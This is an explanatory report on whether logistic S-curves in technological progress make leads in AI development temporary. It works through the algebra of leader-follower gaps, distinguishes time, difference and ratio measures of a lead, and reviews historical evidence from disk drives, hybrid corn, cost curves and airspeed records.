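# Logistic Curves in Technological Progress and the Durability of Leads in AI

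## The question and the terms it needs

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced it between 1838 and 1847 to model a population that grows freely while it is small and slows down as its members compete for food and living space. Writers on technology use it to describe how the performance of a machine or method improves over the years. They often call it an S-curve, a looser term for any curve that starts slowly, steepens and flattens out.

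If artificial intelligence improves along a logistic curve, it seems that the leading developer will reach the flat part first and slow down, while the developers behind keep improving until they have nearly caught up. Some people conclude that no company or country can stay ahead in AI for long.

### The argument step by step

1. Capability in a technology approaches a ceiling along an S-curve.
2. Followers travel the same curve as the leader, only later.
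3. So the gap between leader and follower closes as both come near the ceiling.
4. So leads are temporary, and nobody can keep one for long.

People rarely put all four steps together. The first circulates as a slogan, "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the slogan as annoying but technically true, since no process can grow forever. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, goes further and argues that AI has already passed its inflection point, the moment of fastest growth. The later steps appear in a view that *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrases and argues against. On that view, many projects will share in AI progress through trade and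 theft, so the front-runner will always have rivals that are only slightly less powerful.

The closest scholarly version is *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson. It compares a developer at the frontier, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold every year, with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Each further multiplication of compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) brings a smaller improvement than the last, so in their analysis the gap between the two widens, peaks, and then shrinks towards zero. They measured the gap in training loss, roughly how badly a model predicts text. The result concerns models that learn from a fixed body of human writing. The researchers were unsure whether it carries over to models that learn by trial and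 error or from data they generate themselves, and they allowed that a tiny difference in loss might decide a contest between adversaries.

Their follower also differs from the one in step 2 because it moves along the curve more slowly than the leader, rather than at the same pace after a delay. This difference matters a good deal for what "catching up" means.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the world, so historical evidence can support or weaken them. Step 3 is mathematics, and it holds only if the leader and follower face the same ceiling and the follower keeps advancing, two conditions that the short version leaves out. Step 4 adds more than it seems to, because a gap that eventually closes may stay open for a very long time. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving notes in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) that income per head in Mali was about a fifth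 of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the benefits of industrial technology did eventually reach the whole world. Even a short lead could have permanent effects if its holder uses it to do something that rivals cannot undo after catching up.

### Why it matters for AI

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two conflicting views of competition in advanced AI. In the first, AI transforms economies but spreads. Rivals invest, imitate and move resources around, so early advantages shrink, and the only real uncertainty is how fast. In the second, AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that lets a leader entrench itself permanently. A government that wrongly expects leads to be permanent will overreact to ones that would have faded anyway, while a government that wrongly expects AI to spread may let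 a lasting advantage form as it waits.

Several practical decisions depend on how long a lead in AI lasts. An investor who pays for ever larger training runs wants to know whether the money buys a lasting lead or one of some months. States that restrict a rival's access to advanced chips assume that having less compute will keep the rival's AI weaker. For capabilities with a ceiling, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that such controls only delay the rival, provided its hardware and algorithms keep improving at some exponential rate. Delay also matters to regulators. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period in which a few large organisations hold capabilities that nobody else has. During this period, regulators can aim rules at those few organisations, which can develop safety procedures before the capabilities become widespread,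 but a small group can also accumulate power.

Another question is whether a short lead is worth racing for. Much of that debate uses the term decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a level of advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma). As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the rivals of the time, so a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

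Kokotajlo argued that a short lead in AI could reach that level. He reasoned that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI makes change ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, and gaps of that size are common between technology projects today. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate, even if progress was gradual and widely spread. He later withdrew a key part of this argument, about how easily a project could keep such a lead, because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead.

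### Four kinds of growth

Whether a lead lasts depends heavily on the kind of growth. A rumour spreading through a town of 10,000 people shows the main kinds.

Suppose one person tells a story to ten new people every day and nobody else repeats it. The number of people who know it rises by ten a day. This is linear growth, in which a quantity increases by the same amount in each period.

Now suppose that everyone who hears the rumour passes it on to one new person each day. The number who have heard it doubles daily, from one to two to four, and passes a thousand on the tenth day. This is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage in each period. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates the difference with one AI system that gains a fixed number of new skills every year and another whose capabilities rise by a constant percentage.

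The town is finite, though, and tellers soon start meeting people who already know. If they pick their listeners at random, growth is fastest when half the town has heard. After that it slows, because most listeners already know, and the last few hundred people hear only gradually. This is logistic growth, and its first days look almost exactly like exponential growth.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential. The rumour could spread this way if it became more exciting as more people heard it, so that each person told more people per day. The first doubling might take eight days, the next four, then two, then one, and so on. Any number of these doublings takes less than sixteen days in total, so on paper the number of people who know becomes infinite on the sixteenth day. In practice the town runs out of people first. People who expect such a curve for AI usually point to a feedback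 loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes.

Someone who counted how many people had heard the rumour on each of the first five days, but did not know the town's size, could not tell from the counts whether it would stop at a thousand people or a million. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about epidemics. A forecaster who knows how quickly the disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict where the curve will bend. Without an understanding of the process, knowing for certain that a ceiling exists is not enough to predict when the curve will reach it.

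### Performance, adoption and test scores

Evidence for the first premise often comes from charts that look alike and measure different things.

The performance of a technology is how well it does its job, such as how fast an aircraft flies or how strongly a program plays chess. Adoption is how many people use it and how much. Sytsma separates the two in his model, where "technology quality" means how effectively AI raises productivity, regardless of the scale of use, and "deployment" means how far an economy has turned that capability into productive work. Adoption has the same obvious reason to follow an S-curve as the rumour. Once every household owns a telephone, the share of households with one cannot rise, however much telephones improve. So charts showing that refrigerators, radios and smartphones all spread along S-curves give little support to the claim that their performance levels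 off. A country with slightly worse AI than its rival may also put it to far wider use.

Test scores can mislead in a subtler way. AI developers commonly report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark, which is a standard test. That score must flatten as it nears 100%, whatever happens to the underlying ability. Suppose one model gets 99% of single steps right and another gets 99.9%. They look about equal on a chart, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes. On a job of a hundred steps, where every step must succeed and errors are independent, the first model finishes about 37% of the time and the second about 90%.

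Fogelson and colleagues generalized this observation. On any performance measure that never falls as compute rises and that has an upper limit, two developers whose compute grows exponentially will end up with the same score, even if one's compute grows more slowly. Without an upper limit, this convergence is not guaranteed, and on many such measures the gap persists or grows forever.

Their example is a pair of software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants fewer errors between checks. Her success rate cannot exceed 100%, so in time the expensive model and the cheap one will serve her equally well. The other wants to hand over the longest task she can at a tolerable risk of failure, so a larger model continues to be worth more to her. The same split appears in figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's time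 horizon is the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Fogelson and colleagues used one underlying trend to plot the gap between a frontier model and a slower follower in two ways. The gap in time horizon keeps growing, while the gap in success rate on tasks of a fixed length grows and then closes.

Both engineers' measures are valid. Some purposes have a ceiling. A budget smartphone now beats the world chess champion, so somebody who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program. A dangerous capability can work like this too, if most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a certain threshold. But convergence on a bounded test is weak evidence that the underlying abilities have converged. Gundlach and colleagues conceded that their own benchmark results might reflect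 the narrowness of the tests.

### Three ways to measure a lead

A lead can mean at least three things. The time lead is how long a follower takes to reach a capability after the leader has reached it. The other two compare the leader's and follower's capabilities on the same date, one as a difference and the other as a ratio. The table below uses invented numbers for a technology with a ceiling of 100.

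| Year | Leader | Follower | Year in which the leader reached the follower's present level | Time lead | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 2 years | 10 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 3 | 1 year | 30 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 96 | 90 | 5 | 3 years | 6 | 1.07 |

Between year 2 and year 4 the time lead halves, the difference triples and the ratio falls a little. The follower is therefore catching up if measured by the time lead but falling behind if measured by the difference. By year 8 the reverse is true. The difference has nearly vanished, but the time lead is the longest in the table, because even a few points take years to gain near the ceiling.

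Kokotajlo found this confusion in his own argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two rival projects to identical cars that accelerate one after the other up the ramp to a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for discoveries that everybody can use. So if a project produces only a small part of the world's progress, its lead in time shrinks automatically as progress speeds up, even if its stock of private ideas is growing.

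The opposite happens in the model of Gundlach and colleagues. At the growth rates they assume, the meek developer needs almost two years to make the progress that the frontier developer makes in one. It reaches the leader's tenth-year level in about its nineteenth year, and the delay keeps growing. Meanwhile, the difference in loss shrinks towards zero. Whether the meek developer is catching up therefore depends on whether one cares about the difference in performance at a given time or the number of years it takes to reach the same performance.

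All three measures also treat capability as a single number. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes crowding, in which developers reach similar overall performance, from monoculture, in which their strengths and weaknesses also become similar. Two developers with equal overall scores may each be well ahead in different areas. Some prizes, such as a government contract for the best-performing model, go entirely to whoever ranks first. Fogelson and colleagues note that an advantage too small to matter in ordinary use can still decide who wins such a prize.

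## What a logistic curve implies for the gap between leader and follower

Step 3 of the argument holds that the gap between leader and follower closes as both approach the ceiling. We can test this with algebra alone. On a logistic curve, the difference between the two developers' performance shrinks toward zero and the ratio falls toward 1, but the time lead stays the same. Even when both are close to perfect, the follower still fails more often than the leader by an almost constant factor.

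The equation and its solution are textbook material. The formulas for the gap, the table and all worked figures without a named source are this report's own calculations from that equation.

### The equation behind the curve

The logistic equation describes how fast capability C grows at any moment:

dC/dt = r × C × (1 − C/K)

The left-hand side is the speed of growth, for example in points per year. It depends on three factors:

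- C is the capability reached so far. The more there is, the faster it grows, just as a rumour spreads faster when more people are telling it. In a technology, this could represent engineers who use today's tools to build better ones.
- r is the growth rate. If r is 1 a year, a capability far below its ceiling multiplies by about 2.7 every year.
- 1 − C/K is the fraction of the ceiling K that remains to be gained. At 1% of the ceiling it equals 0.99, and growth is almost exponential. At 90% it equals 0.1, so the percentage growth rate is a tenth of r. In a technology, this could represent a dwindling supply of possible improvements.

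In biology, K is the carrying capacity, which the calculus textbook from OpenStax defines as the largest population that an environment can sustain indefinitely.

Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where C is half of K, because the product of C and 1 − C/K is largest there. Capability then grows at a rate of rK/4, which is a quarter of the ceiling per year when r = 1 per year.

To find the curve itself, put everything that contains C on one side:

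dC / [C(1 − C/K)] = r dt

The fraction on the left splits into 1/C + 1/(K − C), and integrating both sides gives

ln[C / (K − C)] = r(t − t0)

Here t0 is the midpoint, the date on which C reaches half the ceiling. Solving for C produces the S-curve:

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

The ratio C/(K − C) in the preceding line matters just as much for the question of leads. It is what a developer has gained divided by what it has left to gain, and it grows exponentially forever, even as C flattens out.

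### A follower six months behind

Now put a follower on the same curve with a delay of τ, so that its capability today equals the leader's capability τ ago. Write L for the leader's capability and F for the follower's. Their ratio is

L/F = (1 + x·e^(rτ)) / (1 + x), where x = e^(−r(t − t0))

Long before the midpoint, x is very large and the ratio is close to e^(rτ). The ratio then falls steadily, and is close to 1 long after the midpoint, when x is close to zero.

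The difference behaves in another way. If s is the time since the date halfway between the two developers' midpoints, then

L − F = K·sinh(rτ/2) / (cosh(rs) + cosh(rτ/2))

The functions sinh and cosh are standard combinations of exponentials. The term cosh(rs) is smallest when s is zero and grows exponentially as s moves away from zero in either direction. The difference therefore peaks at s = 0, where it equals K·tanh(rτ/4), and later decays exponentially.

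The gap widens while the leader is improving faster than the follower, and it peaks when they improve at the same rate. On a logistic curve, the rate of improvement depends only on the distance from half the ceiling, so the rates match when the leader is as far above that level as the follower is below it. After that, the follower improves faster and the gap narrows.

This example uses r = 1 per year and a delay of six months. At that rate, each developer needs about 4.4 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. The shortfall in the last column is the remaining distance to the ceiling.

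| Years after the leader's midpoint | Leader (% of ceiling) | Follower (% of ceiling) | Difference (points, before rounding) | Leader's capability ÷ follower's | Follower's shortfall ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.64 | 1.01 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 56.2 | 43.8 | 12.4 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 62.2 | 10.9 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
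| 3 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 2.8 | 1.03 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 1.004 | 1.64 |

The ratio of leader to follower starts near e^0.5, or 1.65. The difference peaks at about 12% of the ceiling three months after the leader's midpoint. By three years after that midpoint, the difference is about 3% of the ceiling, and it then shrinks by roughly 63% a year. Step 3 is therefore correct for both the difference and the ratio.

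The size of the peak depends on the growth rate and the delay only through their product, rτ, so a delay is long or short only relative to the time the technology takes to mature. If the follower were two years behind instead of six months, the difference would peak at 46% of the ceiling, and if it were one month behind, at about 2%.

### The same delay without a ceiling

The follower's delay does not close the gap by itself. To see this, keep the six months and change the curve.

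Under linear growth of ten points a year, the follower is always five points behind, but the ratio of the leader's points to the follower's falls from 2 when the leader has 10 points to about 1.05 when it has 100.

Under exponential growth with r = 1 a year, the ratio of leader to follower stays at 1.65. When the leader is at 10, the follower is at about 6, and when the leader is at 1,000, the follower is at about 607. The difference has grown a hundredfold, although the follower is still half a year behind.

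Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, showed that on exponential trends the time lead equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, divided by the growth rate. A ratio of 1.65 corresponds to a lead of six months when the growth rate r is 1 a year, and ten years in an economy that grows at 5% a year. Sicherl proposed measuring inequality by time as well as by size. In his example, men's average real wage in 1976 was 37% higher than women's, and men had reached the women's 1976 level seven years earlier, in 1969.

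The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so a follower that stays 1.6 times weaker than the leader for several years might be on either kind of curve. The ratio of leader to follower will eventually fall to 1 only if the curve is logistic.

### How long the leader is alone

Some uses of a technology become possible only above a certain level of performance. Suppose an AI system must reach a fixed level before it can find serious software flaws faster than people can repair them. If the leader reaches that level on 1 January and the follower is six months behind, only the leader has the capability until 1 July.

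On any curve that keeps rising, a follower with a fixed delay reaches each level that much later than the leader, by definition. In the worked example, the leader is alone above 10% of the ceiling for six months, and the same is true for 50% and 99%. The flattening of the curve therefore doesn't shorten the leader's time alone above a given level. The only exceptions are levels at or above the ceiling, which neither developer ever reaches.

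A steeper curve does not lengthen the delay between the leader and the follower, but it changes how far apart they are at a given time. If the curve in the example were four times as steep, the same six-month delay would put the leader at 73% of the ceiling and the follower at 27% when the gap between them is widest.

Another advantage of the time lead is that, unlike the difference and the ratio, it does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose two analysts score the same systems, and one reports the square of the other's scores. They will disagree about the difference and the ratio on every date but agree on when each developer passed any given level, because squaring positive scores changes the numbers but not the dates. The choice of scale can also affect whether a gap in capability closes.

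So someone who expects levelling-off to make leads harmless has to explain why the period when only the leader has a given capability does not matter. They could argue that this period will be too short for the leader to do much, or that no level of capability below the ceiling allows anything irreversible, but the shape of the curve supports neither claim.

### What remains of the lead near the ceiling

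The gap between leader and follower stays constant when capability is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of C/(K − C). On this scale the logistic curve is a straight line with slope r, and the follower's line runs parallel to the leader's, rτ below it. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to convert expected scores into points.

*Electricity in international comparison* (Kleidon, Lesch and Conser, 2025) compares the growth of wind and solar power in Germany, the European Union, the United States, China, India and the world. For each year from 2000 to 2024, it divides wind and solar output by the output of all other sources. On a logarithmic axis, these ratios rose along nearly straight and strikingly parallel lines, with Germany in front. The researchers suggest that each country's most important decision was when to start. Their data are market shares, so they are not evidence that a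 technology's performance follows a logistic curve, but they do illustrate a persistent lead on this scale.

A lead that persists in log-odds has a practical meaning when capability is a success rate and the ceiling is 100%. Five years after the leader's midpoint, the two developers in the table succeed in 99.3% and 98.9% of cases, and few customers would notice the difference. But in 10,000 attempts the leader fails about 67 times and the follower about 110 times. The follower's failure rate is 1.64 times the leader's, and this ratio rises towards 1.65 as both improve.

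In each row of the table, the ratio of capabilities multiplied by the ratio of shortfalls equals e^(rτ), or about 1.65. Nearly all of the lead appears in the ratio of capabilities at the start and in the ratio of shortfalls by the end.

In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes progress in self-driving cars and production software as a "march of nines", in which every additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A logistic curve has almost exactly this property near its ceiling. With r = 1 a year, getting from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 years, and so does getting from 99.9% to 99.99%. The follower reaches each nine six months after the leader.

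Long tasks magnify such differences, as in the earlier example of the hundred-step job. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

If capability in the example now means the share of single steps that a system gets right, then three years after the leader's midpoint, the leader can finish tasks of about 14 steps half the time, and the follower tasks of about 9. After five years, those lengths are 103 and 63 steps. After seven years they are roughly 760 and 460, although both systems now get more than 99.8% of single steps right. The difference in task length keeps growing, as it did when Fogelson and colleagues plotted time horizons.

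The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant during a task, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that real models depart from these assumptions. They gave each model a list that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one's accuracy fell below half within 15 turns. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, unless they reasoned before answering. This effect makes long tasks harder than the formula implies.

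In a further test, the researchers counted how many steps models could carry out in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Newer models would score differently from these 2025 ones, but the result shows how far apart two leading systems can be on a long task made up of very easy steps.

The right scale for measuring the lead depends on how much damage a failure does. Near the ceiling, the lead has practically disappeared for tasks where mistakes are easy to repair, but it remains for tasks where one undetected error ruins a month of work or lets an attacker in.

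### When the assumptions fail

So far the follower has had the same growth rate as the leader, a constant delay and the same ceiling.

Suppose the follower passes its midpoint six months after the leader and has a growth rate 20% lower. It then reaches 99% of the ceiling about 20 months after the leader does. As with the meek developer of Gundlach and colleagues, the time lead keeps growing while the difference in capability shrinks toward zero. If the follower's growth rate is instead 25% higher than the leader's, it draws level two and a half years after the leader's midpoint, at 92% of the ceiling, and then takes the lead.

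Being ahead can change the growth rates. Sytsma's model for RAND tracks gaps between two economies in technology, deployment and hardware. Better technology makes wider deployment easier, and the leader learns from that deployment how to improve the technology further.

Followers often learn from the leader, so their delay need not stay constant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through both its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stop advancing and remain ahead).

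If the delay is constant, the calendar lag equals the catch-up time. In Gan's main example, the lag is six months but catching up takes twelve. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, but diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows, so closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own slow research. If that research has a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, closing an initial gap G takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. Gan took the two durations from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations rather than estimates.

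Gan's model has no logistic ceiling, but a leader close to such a ceiling barely improves. The delay of a follower that relies on copying might then grow just as the difference in capability disappears. The opposite can happen if the follower's resources keep growing. If both sides in Gan's model pause while continuing to add computing power, the capability gap stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years.

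Different growth rates and changing delays affect how long the follower takes to catch up, but the capability gap eventually closes as long as the follower keeps advancing towards the same ceiling as the leader. If the follower's ceiling is lower, perhaps because it lacks some data or equipment, a gap remains. For example, if the leader's ceiling is 100 and the follower's is 90, the gap settles at 10. The follower trails by 1.2 years at a level of 80 and by 2.9 years at 89, and it never reaches 90.

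A shared ceiling can also move. China generated about ten times as much electricity in 2024 as in 2000, so the most that wind and solar could supply also rose about tenfold. Kleidon and colleagues could correct for this by dividing by each year's total generation, a published statistic. No comparable figure exists for the ceiling of AI capability.

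## Whether technologies have followed S-curves, and whether the ceiling can be predicted

The formulas for the gap took the ceiling as given. Step 1 of the argument is that real technologies approach a ceiling along an S-curve. The historical evidence for this is good for adoption but rather poor for performance. Even where a ceiling certainly exists, its height is very hard to estimate from measurements made in the early years.

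### Why adoption is often logistic

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers switched to hybrid corn, a more productive kind of seed. For each state he fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids, which gave him three numbers for when adoption took off, how fast it rose, and the level at which it stopped. He attributed much of the variation between states to profit, since adoption rose faster and stopped at a higher level where hybrids added more to a farmer's income. So even for one technology in one country, some late-adopting states had a different ceiling from the early adopters.

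John Fisher and Robert Pry extended the idea in 1971 to products that replace one another, such as synthetic and natural fibres. They assumed that the percentage growth of the new product's share is proportional to the share the old product still holds. This produces a logistic curve, so the log-odds of the new product's share rise in a straight line over time. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) places their model among methods that concentrate on competition between technologies, and notes the objection that technologies also interact in other ways. For instance, better batteries help solar panels spread.

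A new product spreads like a rumour, from its users to a shrinking number of non-users. Forecasters can often estimate the ceiling in advance because it is the number of possible users.

The speed of an aircraft doesn't depend on how many people have yet to hear about it. Something else may run out, such as the supply of good ideas or the strength of a material, but the logistic equation requires it to run out in proportion to the progress already made, and nothing guarantees that. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives two conditions for logistic growth: something that can multiply, and a limited niche for it to fill. Modis, a forecaster who had by then fitted logistic curves for 22 years, also accepts a good fit over a large part of the curve as evidence in its own right. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trust fit much less.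 They quote a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who generated data from known processes and found that goodness of fit was a poor guide to which process had produced them.

### Foster's curve and the disk-drive test

The claim that performance follows an S-curve owes much to Richard Foster, a management consultant who published *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* in 1986. Foster plotted performance against the effort firms had put into a technology, rather than against time. Early effort achieves little, because engineers are still learning the basics. Progress then becomes easy, until the technology nears its limits and each further improvement takes more effort. A newcomer with a different technology can eventually outperform the older one, even if it performs worse at first.

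On a chart of performance against time, a technology may look exhausted when its makers have merely stopped spending money on it. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, list several explanations for such slowdowns. Foster thought maturity might be an innate feature of every technology. Others blamed limits of scale and complexity, a shortage of new ways to combine existing parts, or people abandoning a technology once they see others leaving it. A physical limit would hold back the leader and the follower alike, while abandonment holds back only those who leave.

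Clayton Christensen, a business scholar, examined Foster's framework in two 1992 papers on the disk-drive industry. The first dealt with components, such as the heads that read and write data. Individual components improved along S-curves, but some firms got far more out of an old component than their rivals did before the curve flattened. Christensen suggested that a firm's progress might stall because its managers had predicted a limit and moved their engineers elsewhere.

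The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), dealt with changes in architecture, the way the parts fit together, such as the move to smaller drives. New entrants had an advantage over established firms in this kind of innovation, but not in developing new components.

Both results complicate the argument about leads. If firms using the same component reach different ceilings, a gap between them can persist after progress levels off. And when the architecture changes, a follower may overtake the leader instead of gradually catching up. However, both results come from the disk drive industry, which moves unusually fast.

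### Steps, waits and steady percentages

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve more broadly in 2005, with 14 technologies from four markets. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed several times, and others never crossed. In the standard picture, a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and finishes above it.

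In the 2012 paper, Sood and colleagues turned this finding into a forecasting method called Step And Wait. It predicts how long a technology will stay at its present level and how far it will then jump, based on factors such as the technology's age and the number of competing technologies. They compared it with eight other methods on 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total. Step And Wait predicted better than traditional methods such as the S-shaped Bass and Gompertz curves. Exponential rules did not generalize either. Moore's law, popularly stated as a doubling of chip performance about every 18 months, did not hold for every technology even within a single market.

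When progress comes in steps, the gap between leader and follower can open and close even if the delay between them stays constant. Suppose the leader jumps from 20 to 50 in January and the follower makes the same jump in July. The follower is 30 points behind for six months, then level until the next step. An observer who compares them in August will conclude that the lead has gone, although the follower's delay is still six months. Some of the wait between steps may also be commercial. Sood and colleagues point out that firms sometimes hold a product back until it suits them to sell it, so a flat line in product data does not prove that research has stalled.

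Costs change more smoothly. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected price or cost data for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data available by some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

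In the generalized version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Their accuracy was similar because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so doublings came at regular intervals. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and in most cases the forecasts from both laws were wrong in the same direction.

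The most elaborate of the six formulas combined Wright's and Moore's laws. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

None of the six formulas contains a ceiling. The study therefore shows that forecasters could do reasonably well without one over a few decades, but not that a curve with a ceiling would have done worse. Whether progress appears to level off also depends on the measure. A chart of unit cost flattens as the cost approaches zero, but the number of units a dollar buys, which is the reciprocal of unit cost, can rise without limit.

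Under Wright's law, progress could also slow without any limit on performance. Suppose a factory has made a million units and continues to make a million a year because everyone who wants the product already buys it. Its cumulative production doubles after one year, then after two more, then after another four. Each doubling reduces the cost by the same percentage but takes twice as long as the one before. An analyst might mistake this slowdown for a technical ceiling, although it happens because demand has stopped growing.

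### How short S-curves add up to a long exponential

A technology can hit a ceiling while the field it belongs to keeps improving. The official airspeed record, for example, rose from 204 km/h in 1913 to 755 km/h in 1939 and 3,331 km/h in 1965. It grew 3.7-fold in the first 26 years and 4.4-fold in the next 26, an average of 5% to 6% a year in both periods.

According to Astral Codex Ten, that growth came from three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and gave way to a better one. A propeller aircraft with a piston engine set the 1939 speed record. Fifty years later, the fastest aircraft of that type was only about 13% faster, while jets had long since passed three times the speed of sound.

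An example with invented numbers shows why the sum of such curves looks exponential. The three technologies below each follow a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.3 a year. Each later technology has a ceiling four times as high as the one before and reaches its midpoint 20 years later. The frontier is the best of the three.

| Year | First technology (ceiling 100) | Second (ceiling 400) | Third (ceiling 1,600) | Frontier |
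|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 95 | 19 | 0 | 95 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| 30 | 100 | 381 | 76 | 381 |
| 40 | 100 | 399 | 800 | 800 |
| 50 | 100 | 400 | 1,524 | 1,524 |
| 60 | 100 | 400 | 1,596 | 1,596 |
| 70 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The frontier roughly doubles every decade for fifty years. If new technologies kept arriving on this schedule, the pattern would repeat every 20 years at four times the size, so the frontier would grow indefinitely at an average rate of ln(4)/20, or about 7% a year. In general, the rate is ln(q)/T, where q is the ratio between successive ceilings and T is the time between midpoints. This holds as long as each technology, while young, grows faster than this average.

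The table doesn't show the pauses in the frontier's growth. Between year 10 and year 16 the frontier gains only 4%, and anyone who knew only the first technology would see a finished S-curve. Four years later the frontier has doubled. The successor had already reached 93 in year 16 but had not yet overtaken the older technology. Modis calls such sequences cascades and calculates that succession is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches 90%. In this example the new process is about 2% complete at that point.

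If a follower is one year behind the leader on every technology, the gap has almost closed by year 16, when the leader is at 99.2 and the follower at 98.9. But in year 20 the leader is at 200 and the follower at 170. Step 3 of the argument therefore holds for each technology separately, but the gap reopens whenever a successor takes over. It closes permanently only if the last curve in the series flattens.

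Such series do end. In the table, no fourth technology arrives, so the frontier gains less than 5% in the decade after year 50. The airspeed record rose another 6% between 1965 and 1976, when the Lockheed SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h, and nobody has broken it in the fifty years since. Faster flight is physically possible. An experimental rocket plane, the X-15, exceeded 7,000 km/h in 1967, but it was ineligible for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the series to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. So a forecaster in 1965 would have had to predict government budgets as well as engine design.

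### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Even if a technology follows a single logistic curve, small measurement errors make it unreliable to predict the ceiling by fitting the curve to the first years of data. With perfect measurements the method would work, since the curve has three unknowns (growth rate, ceiling and midpoint) and three exact points determine them.

Compare the logistic curve C with the exponential E that matches it in the distant past:

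E = K·e^(r(t − t0))

Dividing C by E gives

C/E = 1 − C/K

The logistic curve therefore lies below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%. This difference contains all the information about the ceiling, but errors in measuring a technology's performance are often at least as large.

Suppose an analyst knows the exponential exactly and estimates C/E, the ratio of the actual level to that exponential, with an error of up to 10%. If the technology is at 10% of its ceiling, the true ratio is 0.9 and the estimate may be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99. The estimated ceiling could then be anywhere from about 5 to 100 times the present level. With a slightly larger error, the data would be compatible with no ceiling. If the technology is at half its ceiling, the same 10% error puts the estimated ceiling between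 1.8 and 2.2 times the present level.

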